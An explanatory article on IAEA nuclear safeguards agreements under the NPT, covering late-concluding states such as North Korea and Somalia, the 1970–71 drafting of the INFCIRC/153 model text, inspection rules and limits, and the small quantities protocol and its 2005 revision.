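Six months later, on 24 March 1993, the president announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then abandoned them. Vastrap had two shafts prepared for underground tests in the 1970s. South Africa never carried out a test there, so the team's finding was correct, but the 1992 report did not mention the site's original purpose. This was less of a failure than it sounds, because the safeguards agreement required South Africa to declare its nuclear material, and the weapons no longer existed by the time the agreement entered into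 force.

After the announcement, the IAEA brought in weapons experts and examined the old programme directly. By September 1993 it had examined thousands more operating records from the pilot plant. It concluded that the uranium-235 balance was now consistent, allowing for normal uncertainty, and that the plant could not be shown to have made more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. The discrepancy at the larger plant, which made low-enriched fuel, was still unexplained, and the IAEA had given it lower priority.

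The paperwork was slow even in this friendly case. The general part of the subsidiary arrangements entered into force in August 1992, eleven months after the agreement and well past the 90-day target. Eight of the fourteen documents covering individual plants were still unfinished in September 1993, although inspectors had carried out more than 150 inspections by then.

A stricter deadline might have brought the first inspection forward by a few weeks. It could have done little to shorten the two years of checking that followed, which depended on old records and on how much South Africa was willing to reveal.

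## States that left the agreement unconcluded

Somalia joined the NPT in March 1970, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 2026, according to IAEA treaty records (2026). This took 56 years, compared with 68 days for South Africa.

Somalia took longer than any other state to conclude its safeguards agreement, but for decades many other states had none either. Most of the figures below come from the IAEA's *Plan of Action to Promote the Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements* (2024) and its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

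| Date | NPT parties without a CSA in force |
|---|---|
| September 2002 | 47 |
| May 2005 | 38 |
| June 2010 | 18 |
| 2020 | 9 |
| June 2024 | 4 |
| June 2025 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 1 |

The 2020 figure is the number of states the Director General wrote to that year, asking them to conclude an agreement. The last figure reflects the arrival of Guinea and Somalia, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) welcomed in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

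Shaker's count of agreements implies that at least three dozen NPT states had no safeguards agreement in August 1979, though a few had joined too recently for theirs to be overdue. The backlog was therefore no smaller in 2002 than in 1979. Membership grew by some 80 states over that period, so new members were missing their deadlines about as fast as older members were concluding overdue agreements.

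After 2002, states concluded agreements quickly at first and then more slowly. The number without one fell by about four a year between May 2005 and June 2010, and by one a year over the next fourteen years. Presumably the states that needed only a reminder concluded theirs first.

### Six late states

| State | Joined the NPT | Agreement due | Agreement in force | Time overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
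| Somalia | 5 March 1970 | 1 March 1972 | 10 April 2026 | 54 years |
| Equatorial Guinea | 1 November 1984 | 1 May 1986 | Not in force | Over 40 years so far |
| Guinea | 29 April 1985 | 29 October 1986 | First half of 2026 | Over 39 years |
| North Korea | 12 December 1985 | 12 June 1987 | 10 April 1992 | 4 years 10 months |
| Saudi Arabia | 3 October 1988 | 3 April 1990 | 13 January 2009 | 18 years 9 months |
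| Timor-Leste | 5 May 2003 | 5 November 2004 | Second half of 2024 | About 20 years |

The due dates follow from the rule in Article III.4. Guinea's agreement was in force by 9 June 2026, when Australia mentioned it at the IAEA's Board (Australian Embassy in Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). Saudi Arabia's agreement came with an annex that suspended most of its procedures until some time in the year to June 2025.

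Late agreements were so common that the first few states in an alphabetical list provide examples. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023), compared with the dates on which states joined the treaty, shows that Afghanistan was almost six years late, Algeria six months, Andorra nearly thirteen years and Angola twelve years.

Equatorial Guinea appears to be the last state without an agreement. The government never signed its first text, and the Board approved another between July 2024 and June 2025. In October 2026 its ambassador to the United Nations met the head of the IAEA's New York office to discuss how to join the agency, according to the Government of Equatorial Guinea's *Guinea Ecuatorial aboga por el desarme global* (2026). The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) still listed it as a non-member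 on 28 November. A state can have an agreement without being a member, but nothing suggests that Equatorial Guinea had brought one into force by early December.

### North Korea

North Korea's delay was the shortest in the table and did by far the most damage.

The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor to the nuclear centre at Yongbyon in the 1960s, and the IAEA inspected it from 1977 under an item-specific agreement. North Korea then built a larger reactor at the same site with its own engineers and uranium. This reactor began operating in 1986, and the existing agreement did not cover it.

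North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because Moscow had made membership a condition of supplying nuclear power reactors. The reactors never arrived because the Soviet Union was running out of money and then dissolved, but North Korea was still bound by its promise to accept inspections.

North Korea's failure to conclude an agreement in the first eighteen months may have been partly the IAEA's fault. The journalist Don Oberdorfer recounts in *The Two Koreas* (1997) that the agency sent North Korea the wrong draft, one meant for individual sites, and noticed only in mid-1987, as the deadline arrived. It then gave the government another eighteen months, until December 1988. The story is plausible, since the IAEA already had an agreement of that type with North Korea, but it doesn't excuse much of the delay. The correct model text had been public for fifteen years, and the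 NPT does not provide for an extension. Even counting from December 1988, North Korea was more than three years late.

Politics explains the rest better. North Korea said that it would not sign while the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea and threatened the North with them. It also objected to Team Spirit, the large annual exercise by American and South Korean forces. Article III contains no such conditions, so North Korea was asking for concessions in return for meeting an obligation it already had.

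North Korea got much of what it asked for. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of American ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons from overseas. South Korea's president declared in December that his country had no nuclear weapons on its soil, and in January 1992 the two allies cancelled that year's Team Spirit military exercise. North Korea signed its safeguards agreement on 30 January and brought it into force on 10 April. Bush's decision had more to do with the collapsing Soviet Union than with Korea, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sequence as a bargain. Still, other governments could reasonably have concluded that holding out had won North Korea concessions.

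#### The initial report and the plutonium

North Korea submitted its initial report on 4 May 1992. Besides the research reactor, it listed the larger reactor, a fuel fabrication plant, two much bigger power reactors under construction, and a building called the radiochemical laboratory. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, toured that building the same month and said it would count as a reprocessing plant once finished.

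In the report, North Korea also declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, roughly one per cent of a significant quantity. It said it had produced the plutonium in a single experiment with damaged fuel rods.

Inspectors tested the claim with two kinds of chemical evidence. The first dates the plutonium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of a little over 14 years. Reprocessing strips out the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero, so the ratio between the two gives the age of a sample:

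americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.0485t) − 1

where *t* is the number of years since separation. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after three. If all the plutonium came from one experiment, every sample should give the same date. The samples pointed to at least three separate runs, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The second kind of evidence comes from comparing the plutonium with the waste left behind. The mix of plutonium isotopes in fuel changes as it spends time in a reactor, and plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have the same mix. At Yongbyon they didn't match, so there had to be more waste somewhere, and more plutonium that had once been mixed with it. The chemistry could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

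American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea said the sites were military and had no nuclear purpose, and it refused to let inspectors examine them.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which lets the IAEA go beyond routine visits when the information from a state is not enough for the agency to do its job. North Korea refused. The Board repeated the demand later that month and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea had violated its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

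The Council responded on 11 May with Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honour its agreement but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, and negotiated with the United States instead. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Safeguards in North Korea were still on the Board's agenda in September 2026, as EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) records.

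### Why governments were late

Laura Rockwood, a former safeguards lawyer at the IAEA, divides the states that lag behind into the unwilling, the unaware and the unable. North Korea was plainly unwilling, but most of the others are harder to classify.

The IAEA sorts the obstacles it has met in two decades of trying to persuade governments into policy, legislative, administrative and technical factors. Some fit Rockwood's first group, such as reluctance to accept "intrusive" inspections and the expectation of economic or security benefits in return. Far more concern governments with other priorities. Officials have never heard of safeguards, or find them too technical. The experts who understand the subject have no access to the ministries that conclude treaties. Nobody in the government is responsible for counting nuclear material, often because the country has very little of it.

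States outside the IAEA are further handicapped because their officials have no working contact with the agency's staff. As of 2024, the IAEA named North Korea as the only non-member with substantial nuclear activities and expected the other non-members to know little about what the agency does.

Somalia's agreement fell due in 1972, almost nineteen years before its central government collapsed in January 1991. Throughout that time it had a functioning government, a foreign ministry and a model text to copy, but it did not conclude the agreement. War cannot explain the delay in those years, which was probably due to low priority. For the two decades after the collapse, the country had no authority capable of running a nuclear accounting system.

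Guinea-Bissau, which joined the NPT in 1976, got much further before it stalled. According to the IAEA's *Accord entre la Guinée-Bissau et l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique*, the Board approved the country's safeguards agreement on 6 March 2012. Soldiers overthrew the government five weeks later. Guinea-Bissau nevertheless signed in April 2013, and the IAEA signed in June. The government then had only to notify the IAEA in writing that it had met its domestic requirements. The agreement entered into force on 23 June 2022, nine years after the IAEA signed.

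Guinea followed a similar course more slowly. It signed in 2011, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and took about fifteen years to finish the process. A government that signs an agreement is aware of it and willing to accept it, at least at the time. "Unable" also seems too strong, since Guinea ratified other treaties in those years, including the ban on nuclear tests in 2011. Rockwood's three groups may need a fourth, for governments that could have acted at any time but had no particular reason to do so in any given year.

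The IAEA and its leading members did not always press hard either. In September 1989, six months before Saudi Arabia's deadline, the agency's General Conference asked the Director General to consult Middle Eastern states about safeguards on all nuclear installations in the region, according to an IAEA paper published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). The request mainly concerned Israel's reactor. Saudi Arabia had no reactor, so it had little to do in response.

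### What lateness cost

Apart from the supply ban in Article III.2, a state that was late in concluding its safeguards agreement faced little more than a letter from the Director General, an invitation to a seminar or polite criticism from Australia or the EU.

Equatorial Guinea has been in breach of Article III since 1986, and the Board has never reported it to the Security Council. The Board didn't report North Korea either while its safeguards agreement was overdue, a delay of nearly five years. It referred North Korea less than twelve months after the agreement entered into force, because only then did the country have an agreement to violate and a declaration for inspectors to disprove.

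A government with something to hide has reason to keep delaying its safeguards agreement. North Korea would have been safer from the IAEA Board in 1993 if it had never signed one. It would still have faced other pressure, because American intelligence agencies had been watching Yongbyon for years.

### What moved them in the end

For thirty years the IAEA mostly waited for states to come forward to conclude their agreements. In 2000 the NPT's review conference suggested a plan of action to speed up the process, and the agency's General Conference endorsed the idea that September. The first plan dates from 2001 and consists of letters, consultations, legal help, training and many meetings. The IAEA lists 56 outreach events between November 2000 and April 2023, ranging from a gathering in Johannesburg with delegates from 35 African countries to an online session for about ten officials in Samoa.

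Some of these events were aimed at the late states. In May 2007 the IAEA held an event in Vienna for NPT parties that had no safeguards agreement, and 13 of them came. The backlog fell fastest during the period of intense outreach, which suggests the outreach helped, but governments were also under other pressure at the time. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and its allies worried much more about nuclear material in weak states, and in 2004 the Security Council obliged every country to control such material.

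Small states that were late to conclude agreements were also not among the plan's top priorities. The IAEA gives high priority to Additional Protocols with countries that have substantial nuclear activities. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but it also means that states with no facilities and no agreement got less attention from both the IAEA and their own governments.

A newer treaty may have helped Guinea-Bissau bring its safeguards agreement into force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave it until 15 September 2023 to do so, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties*. Since the treaty allows eighteen months, it must have begun to bind Guinea-Bissau in March 2022. The safeguards agreement entered into force that June, fifteen months before the new deadline and 44 years after the NPT's.

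One should not read too much into this, because the Director General had also written to the late states in 2020. Timor-Leste missed a similar deadline in March 2024 by several months. Guinea had been a party to the treaty creating Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone since it took effect in 2009. That treaty also requires comprehensive safeguards, but Guinea took another seventeen years to meet that requirement. A second commitment to accept safeguards evidently works no better than the first unless someone follows it up. Equatorial Guinea may provide another test, since the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Equatorial Guinea* urges it both to ratify the prohibition treaty and to bring its safeguards agreement into force.

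Somalia's final steps were quick. It joined the IAEA on 15 November 2024, and the Board approved its safeguards agreement within the next few months. The cabinet approved the agreement in early March 2026 (Abdullahi 2026, *Somali Cabinet Approves Major Diplomatic Agreements and IAEA Nuclear Safeguards*). Somalia signed it on 23 March, and it was in force 18 days later.

The order of events suggests that Somalia wanted the benefits of IAEA membership, such as help with radiotherapy, agriculture and water, and dealt with safeguards in the process of getting them. Equatorial Guinea's ambassador likewise went to the IAEA's New York office to ask about the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. But membership alone does not ensure that a state concludes a safeguards agreement, since Guinea was already a member and was still among the last three states without one.

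### Were the delays harmless?

Most states that were late to conclude their agreements had no reactor, no enrichment plant and no realistic way to make a weapon. An inspector sent to Tuvalu or Andorra would have found some medical radiation sources and perhaps a little depleted uranium used as shielding. On this view, which matches Shaker's early verdict, Equatorial Guinea's forty-year delay was a paperwork failure.

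This is probably right for the typical late state, but not for North Korea. Its agreement was due on 12 June 1987, and its initial report would have been due by 30 July. By then the reactor at Yongbyon had been running for about a year and a half. While the agreement was overdue, the operators shut the reactor down in 1989 for long enough to remove a good deal of fuel, and carried out the reprocessing runs between 1989 and 1991 that inspectors later detected. If the agreement had been in force, inspectors could have counted the fuel rods going in and coming out, and would not have needed to reconstruct the reactor's history from traces of americium.

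Inspectors might still have failed. Iraq had a CSA in force from 1972 and hid an enrichment programme from inspectors until 1991. North Korea might have refused to sign in 1987 regardless, or expelled the inspectors as soon as they asked a difficult question. But the Yongbyon reactor was large and visible to satellites, so hiding its fuel from cameras installed there would have been much harder than hiding a plant nobody knew about.

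Some of the other late states mined uranium. Niger, one of the world's larger uranium producers, joined the NPT in 1992 but had no CSA in force until 2005. Gabon joined in 1974, mined uranium until 1999 and brought its agreement into force in 2010. Ore concentrate needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, and even a CSA controls it only lightly. But the agreement would have obliged both countries to tell the IAEA about uranium exports to other non-nuclear-weapon states. Without it, the agency had to rely on the buyers for this information.

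The claim that a state needs no inspection because it has no nuclear material is also somewhat circular. In most cases everyone could be fairly confident that the state had none, since reactors are expensive and conspicuous. But without an initial report to check, the IAEA had no means of its own to distinguish a state with no material from one that was hiding it. Until 1992, North Korea had the same legal status as Equatorial Guinea and dozens of other NPT parties whose safeguards agreements were overdue.

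Perhaps the main drawback of tolerating so many harmless delays was that the Board could infer very little about a government's intentions from a missed deadline. Had nearly every state concluded its agreement on time, a country with a working reactor and no agreement would have stood out in July 1987.

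## The model text for comprehensive safeguards

By March 1971, an IAEA committee had written one model text for every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. A government that was late in concluding its agreement could no longer blame the lack of a draft. Each comprehensive agreement since then has followed this text.

### The committee of 1970

The Board of Governors set up the Safeguards Committee at a special meeting on 1 and 2 April 1970, four weeks after the NPT took effect. The Board wanted a first report before 25 August, a week before the treaty's deadline for opening negotiations. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 1930 From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State* (1970), governments first argued over the committee's task. Spain wanted it to revise the IAEA's whole safeguards system. Brazil and Argentina, which hoped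 to keep the agency's role in the NPT small, liked the idea, and India tried to merge it with the American proposal. The United States, Britain and Italy limited the committee to the NPT by agreeing that it would consider the effects on other safeguards afterwards. If Spain had won, the committee would probably have finished too late for the treaty's deadlines.

Any IAEA member could take part in the committee, whether or not it had joined the NPT. Roehrlich's *Negotiating Verification* (2018), a history that draws on the committee's records, finds that Argentina, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all participated actively, though they had little or no intention of signing the treaty. Nearly 50 states attended the 82 meetings between June 1970 and 10 March 1971. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), they settled every difficult point by consensus,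 without a vote.

In *Safeguards*, a set of articles by five of the negotiators, the West German delegate Ungerer (1971) describes four camps. States with little nuclear industry had already ratified the treaty and wanted a quick result. Industrial states had signed but would not ratify until they had seen acceptable inspection terms. Some of these did not belong to Euratom and insisted on the same treatment as its members. Governments outside the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it.

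The industrial states had the most bargaining power, because the treaty would have achieved much less without them. Many governments regarded West Germany as a likely future nuclear power, and Japan had more experience of inspections than any other country. Both worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn commercial secrets, so they wanted limits on what inspectors could see, how long they could stay and how much information the IAEA could demand. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company argued that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter", relying more on statistics and national accounts than on visits, and should not become "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder".

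They got most of these limits. The American delegate, Myron Kratzer, wanted the IAEA to have as much information as possible, but the text lets it require only the minimum it needs. The committee did refuse one far-reaching restriction, South Africa's proposal that inspectors should concern themselves only with material the state had reported. The Hungarian delegate, Otto Lendvai, objected that each government could then decide what to put under safeguards, and most of the other delegates agreed.

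### Accounts, reports and plant designs

The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, has 26 paragraphs of legal principles followed by 90 of procedures and definitions. Its second paragraph gives the IAEA the "right and obligation to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The agency therefore has both the right and the duty to look for material that a government has failed to declare.

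The stated objective is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterrence through the risk of early detection. This is more modest than Article III of the NPT, which aims to prevent diversion. Inspectors can't physically stop a government from taking its own plutonium. But the objective also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the IAEA does not have to show that missing material went into a weapon.

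The procedures begin with the state's own accounts. Each government must set up a national system that divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", places where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The IAEA checks the results with its own measurements. The central figure for each area is:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg. Its books should show 120 kg. If the measured stock is 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for, and the IAEA must state how much of that could be measurement error. Kratzer explains that the agency lacked the staff to run such accounts itself and did not want to intrude so far into plant operations.

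Once the agreement is in force, the state sends its initial report. Inspectors may then visit any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. This broad access lasts until the state and the IAEA have agreed on more limited inspection points, so a government that delays settling those points prolongs the broad access.

The state must also describe each plant's design, including its purpose, capacity, layout and how material moves through it. Inspectors may visit to check the description. If a document is especially sensitive, the state can keep it on its own premises and let IAEA staff read it there. It can also ask for a separate material balance area around a secret manufacturing step, so that inspectors measure the material going in and coming out without watching the process.

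The subsidiary arrangements apply all this to particular plants. They name the "strategic points" where inspectors can best measure or observe material, specify the records that operators must keep, and settle where the IAEA may install its own equipment. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the text explicitly provides for seals and cameras, which reduce the need for visits.

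### Three kinds of inspection

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the initial report and later changes | Any location where the report or a related inspection indicates nuclear material | One week |
| Ad hoc, for imports and exports | Identify material in transit | The place the state has named for the shipment | 24 hours |
| Routine | Compare reports with records, and verify the material | Agreed strategic points, and the records | 24 hours for the most sensitive plants and stores, one week elsewhere; some visits without notice |
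| Special | Follow up a reported loss, or obtain information the IAEA lacks | Additional locations, with the state's agreement | As soon as possible after consultation |

On these visits, inspectors may examine records, measure material, test the plant's instruments and obtain duplicate samples. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff. Government officials may accompany them but must not delay them.

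The model text sets annual ceilings on routine inspections, one of the industrial states' main demands. It measures inspections in inspector-days, each up to eight hours of access by one inspector. The ceilings depend on *E*, the larger of a plant's inventory and annual throughput in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counts at its full weight. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment.

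| Plant holding more than five effective kilograms | Maximum inspector-days a year |
|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent | 30 × √*E*, or 450 if that is higher |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × *E* |

A factory that handles 100 tonnes of 4 per cent enriched uranium a year has an *E* of 100,000 × 0.04², or 160, which gives a limit of 164 inspector-days. The limit for a reprocessing plant that handles 900 kg of plutonium is 900. If the reprocessing plant were four times as large, its limit would only double, so inspectors would have half as much time per kilogram. They could still be present all year, and large plants probably do not need proportionally more inspectors. But measurement errors tend to grow with throughput, so the formula allows the least inspection time per kilogram at the plants where those errors could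 most easily hide the loss of a significant quantity. Imai wondered whether the committee would have written the inspection limits differently if it had had more time.

Special inspections allow the IAEA to go beyond these limits. The state must agree to the extra access, though the Board can declare it "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without delay, as it did with North Korea in 1993. Ungerer told the committee that special inspections were "the most delicate area in the whole inspection process", and Roehrlich notes that the IAEA has almost never used them.

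If the state still refuses, inspectors cannot force their way in, but the Board can report the state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place. The Board does not have to prove diversion, so a government cannot avoid a finding simply by keeping inspectors out.

### What makes it a model text

A model text is a standard agreement that the IAEA's Board has approved and that the IAEA and each state copy, with little change, to make their own agreement. The model for comprehensive safeguards is INFCIRC/153, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which is not binding. Most of its paragraphs begin "The Agreement should provide", and on its cover the Board asks the Director General to use it as "the basis for negotiating" agreements.

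A treaty annex, such as the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, binds a state as soon as the treaty does. Rockwood (2013) points out in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* that a state must consent separately to IAEA safeguards.

A model text also differs from a freely negotiated contract, whose terms depend on what each side can get the other to accept. A government could ask the IAEA to exempt its largest enrichment plant, but the Board could not agree without departing from Article III of the NPT.

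States do have a few choices. INFCIRC/153 has separate cost clauses for IAEA members, which pay their own expenses, and for non-members, which must also reimburse the agency. A state may suspend older safeguards agreements while the new one is in force and accept a simpler procedure for amending the technical part. It may also bring the agreement into force on signature, as South Africa did.

The IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992) with North Korea shows how little else changes. Its articles follow the model's paragraphs in order, mostly word for word. North Korea suspended its older agreement and did not adopt the simpler amendment procedure. It also obtained two small changes to the article on inspectors. If North Korea rejected an inspector, the IAEA had to get its consent to a replacement, whereas the model only requires the IAEA to propose one. The IAEA also had to respect relevant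 North Korean laws as far as the rest of the agreement allowed. Neither change gave North Korea legal grounds to refuse the special inspection.

Larger departures from the model text usually reflect a different kind of commitment. The IAEA observed in 1989 that the Board had approved variations for states with different basic undertakings. The voluntary offers of the nuclear-weapon states are one example. Euratom needed its own version because its members had already given a common authority important powers over safeguards.

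### Should every state get the same text?

The argument for a standard text starts from equal treatment, because a government is more willing to open its plants to inspectors if its competitors must accept the same rules. Australia wanted uniform safeguards partly for this reason, and its *Briefing Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee* reports that Japan wanted all states and groups of states to sign basically similar agreements.

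The IAEA also had little time. By 5 March 1971, 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified the NPT, and most had to bring a safeguards agreement into force within a year. The IAEA could hardly have negotiated every inspection limit with each of them in that time.

Separate negotiations would also have favoured powerful states. A country with a large nuclear industry has more to offer and more experienced negotiators, so it could expect weaker inspections than a small country, even though its plants hold the material that most needs inspecting. If the IAEA wants equal terms and quick agreements, it should settle on one text and refuse to reopen it.

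The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the powerful states did bargain in the committee before the text was final. The limits that West Germany and Japan obtained went into everyone's agreement. That was fairer than private concessions, since other governments could object and everyone got the same terms. But it may also have weakened inspections in countries that had never asked for the limits.

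The main objection to a model text is that any weakness in it is copied into every agreement. Changing an agreement requires the consent of both the state and the IAEA, so with more than 180 agreements in force, a full correction could need that many separate consents.

This has been a serious problem for some kinds of fault, but not for misreadings of the text. Because the agreements share the same wording, the Board could correct a misreading for all of them at once. The committee had left several disputes unresolved and even deleted its definition of "verification". *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) recounts that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors said publicly that they could check only declared material, which contradicted the paragraph requiring safeguards on all material. A study of the negotiating record, finished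 in 1984, tried to establish the original intent, but the US government kept it classified until 1996. By then Iraq's secret programme had been discovered, and the Board had reaffirmed in 1992 that safeguards extend to undeclared material.

Faults in the detailed arrangements took longer to fix. The standard arrangements originally let a state submit a new plant's design as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. In 1992 the Board asked states to submit designs as soon as they decided to build, but the IAEA had to get each state to accept the change. Iran accepted in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule. The IAEA replied that a state cannot change these arrangements on its own.

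The powers missing from the model text were the hardest to add. The Board put them in the Additional Protocol, which each state has to adopt separately, and many still have not. The small quantities protocol, another standard text, also spread a weakness to the states that adopted it.

Individually negotiated agreements would also have needed repair state by state, and the IAEA would first have had to find the different faults in each. The objection therefore supports an annex that members can amend for everyone, rather than free negotiation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such amendments for administrative and technical changes. But an annex would have required the NPT's drafters to settle in 1968 the disputes that later took the committee 82 meetings.

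### Did a ready text save time?

Waiting for the model text at first delayed the original parties. *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971) records that the Board reduced the delay in July 1970 and February 1971 by letting the Director General negotiate with the parts already finished. Finland and Austria initialled agreements soon after the committee completed its work.

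Once the model text existed, a willing government could move fast. South Africa signed its safeguards agreement within weeks of joining the NPT, which it could hardly have done if it had needed to negotiate its own inspection rules. The Euratom states negotiated a special version and did not sign until 1973, though they also had political disputes among themselves to settle.

The model text was much less help to governments that were not trying to conclude an agreement. Most states that were late in 2002 had not yet reached Board approval, though the model was more than thirty years old. In the foreword to *Understanding States' Experiences in Safeguards* (2023), by Mayhew, Kirsten and colleagues, Rockwood reports that officials in states late with safeguards often ask, "what's in it for us?" They find little answer in a standard text, because its terms are the same whether a government signs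 this year or in twenty years.

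## Reduced safeguards for states with little nuclear material

Most of a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) is of little use in a state with no reactor. If the state's only nuclear material is some uranium shielding in a hospital, the rules on plant designs, material balance areas and inspector-days have nothing to apply to. Since the early 1970s the IAEA has offered such states a small quantities protocol (SQP), an annex that suspends most of the agreement's procedures for as long as the state qualifies. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the SQP was meant to make it easier for these states to conclude the CSA that the NPT requires. The Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards* notes that it also saved the IAEA from spending resources on countries with almost nothing to inspect.

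A state with a small quantities protocol (SQP) still needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) and is still bound by its promise to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The protocol suspends only the detailed procedures for checking that it keeps this promise.

### The 1974 text

The IAEA issued a standard small quantities protocol (SQP) in August 1974. To qualify, a state had to stay within set limits on nuclear material and have none in a "facility", such as a reactor or fuel plant. The limits come from a clause in the model agreement that lets any state ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material.

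| Material | SQP limit | One significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90 per cent | 1.1 kg | 28 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4 per cent | 125 kg | 1,875 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5 per cent uranium-235 or less) | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single allowance of 1 kg. Plutonium counts at its full weight, and uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight times its enrichment. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment, so 125 kg of 4 per cent uranium counts as 125 × 5 × 0.04², or 1 kg.

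These limits are strict for material close to weapons use but generous for raw material. *Saudi Nuclear Intentions and the IAEA Small Quantities Protocol*, by the American watchdog group POGO, estimates that 10 tonnes of natural uranium is enough for one to four weapons, depending on the design. To make weapons from it, a state would first need an enrichment plant or a reactor. Putting nuclear material into either would end the state's right to the protocol, but the IAEA would have to find out that this had happened.

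The 1974 text suspended the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material, regular accounting reports, most of the rules on plant designs, and the IAEA's right to carry out inspections. The state still had to keep national accounts of its nuclear material and give the IAEA six months' notice before putting any into a facility. A government could therefore build an entire reactor and remain under the protocol, as long as it had not loaded any fuel.

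The Board of Governors keeps some powers under an SQP. In the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), the articles on urgent action and on reports to the Security Council are in the first part, which an SQP doesn't suspend. Governments would probably have been reluctant to use either power on suspicion alone, and the 1974 text gave the IAEA few ways to gather stronger evidence.

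### Taking a state's word

The IAEA could not properly check whether a state qualified for an SQP, because the protocol suspended the procedures it would have used. Kerr's *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* quotes a 2003 report in which the agency admitted that it had "only very limited means" of verifying that an SQP state was within the limits and had no undeclared activities. In most of these countries, the agency relied mainly on outside information. By mid-2005, 75 states had an SQP in force. Only 20 of them also had an Additional Protocol (AP), and even in those 20 the IAEA could not require an initial report.

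When Saudi Arabia applied for an SQP, for example, the IAEA wrote to its ambassador in Vienna on 9 June 2005 about the conditions for one and about press reports of a small research reactor in the kingdom. He replied the next day that no Saudi installation contained nuclear material and that the supposed reactor was a cyclotron, a particle accelerator that made medical isotopes at a hospital. The IAEA's *Communication from the Resident Representative of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2005) reproduces his letter. The Board approved the safeguards agreement and its SQP six days after his reply.

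The answer was plausible, since many hospitals use cyclotrons, and IAEA officials saw no reason to doubt the Saudi position, according to The New York Sun's *Nuclear Watchdog Exempts Saudis From Inspection*. But the IAEA had no right to send an inspector to the hospital before the agreement entered into force, and under the protocol it would not have that right afterwards either.

Any exemption based on self-declaration is open to abuse if it also removes the means of checking the declaration. A tax office can excuse people on low incomes from filing a return because employers and banks report what they pay them. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is information from countries that export nuclear material, but this doesn't cover uranium that a state mines at home or buys in secret. The exemption therefore lets a government with something to hide avoid inspection altogether, while saving an honest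 government with no nuclear material only a little paperwork.

### The 2005 revision

The IAEA first reported the weakness in its safeguards report for 2003, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022). In May 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, gave the Board two options. It could stop approving SQPs and ask states to give up existing ones, or it could keep the protocol and tighten it. He preferred the first, but on 20 September 2005 the Board chose the second. The revised protocol is in the IAEA's *Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006).

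| | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on nuclear material | As in the table above | Unchanged |
| State with a planned facility, or one that contains no nuclear material | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
| Initial report | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | Ad hoc and special inspections allowed; routine inspections suspended |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before nuclear material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build |
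| Imports and exports of nuclear material | One report a year | One report a year |

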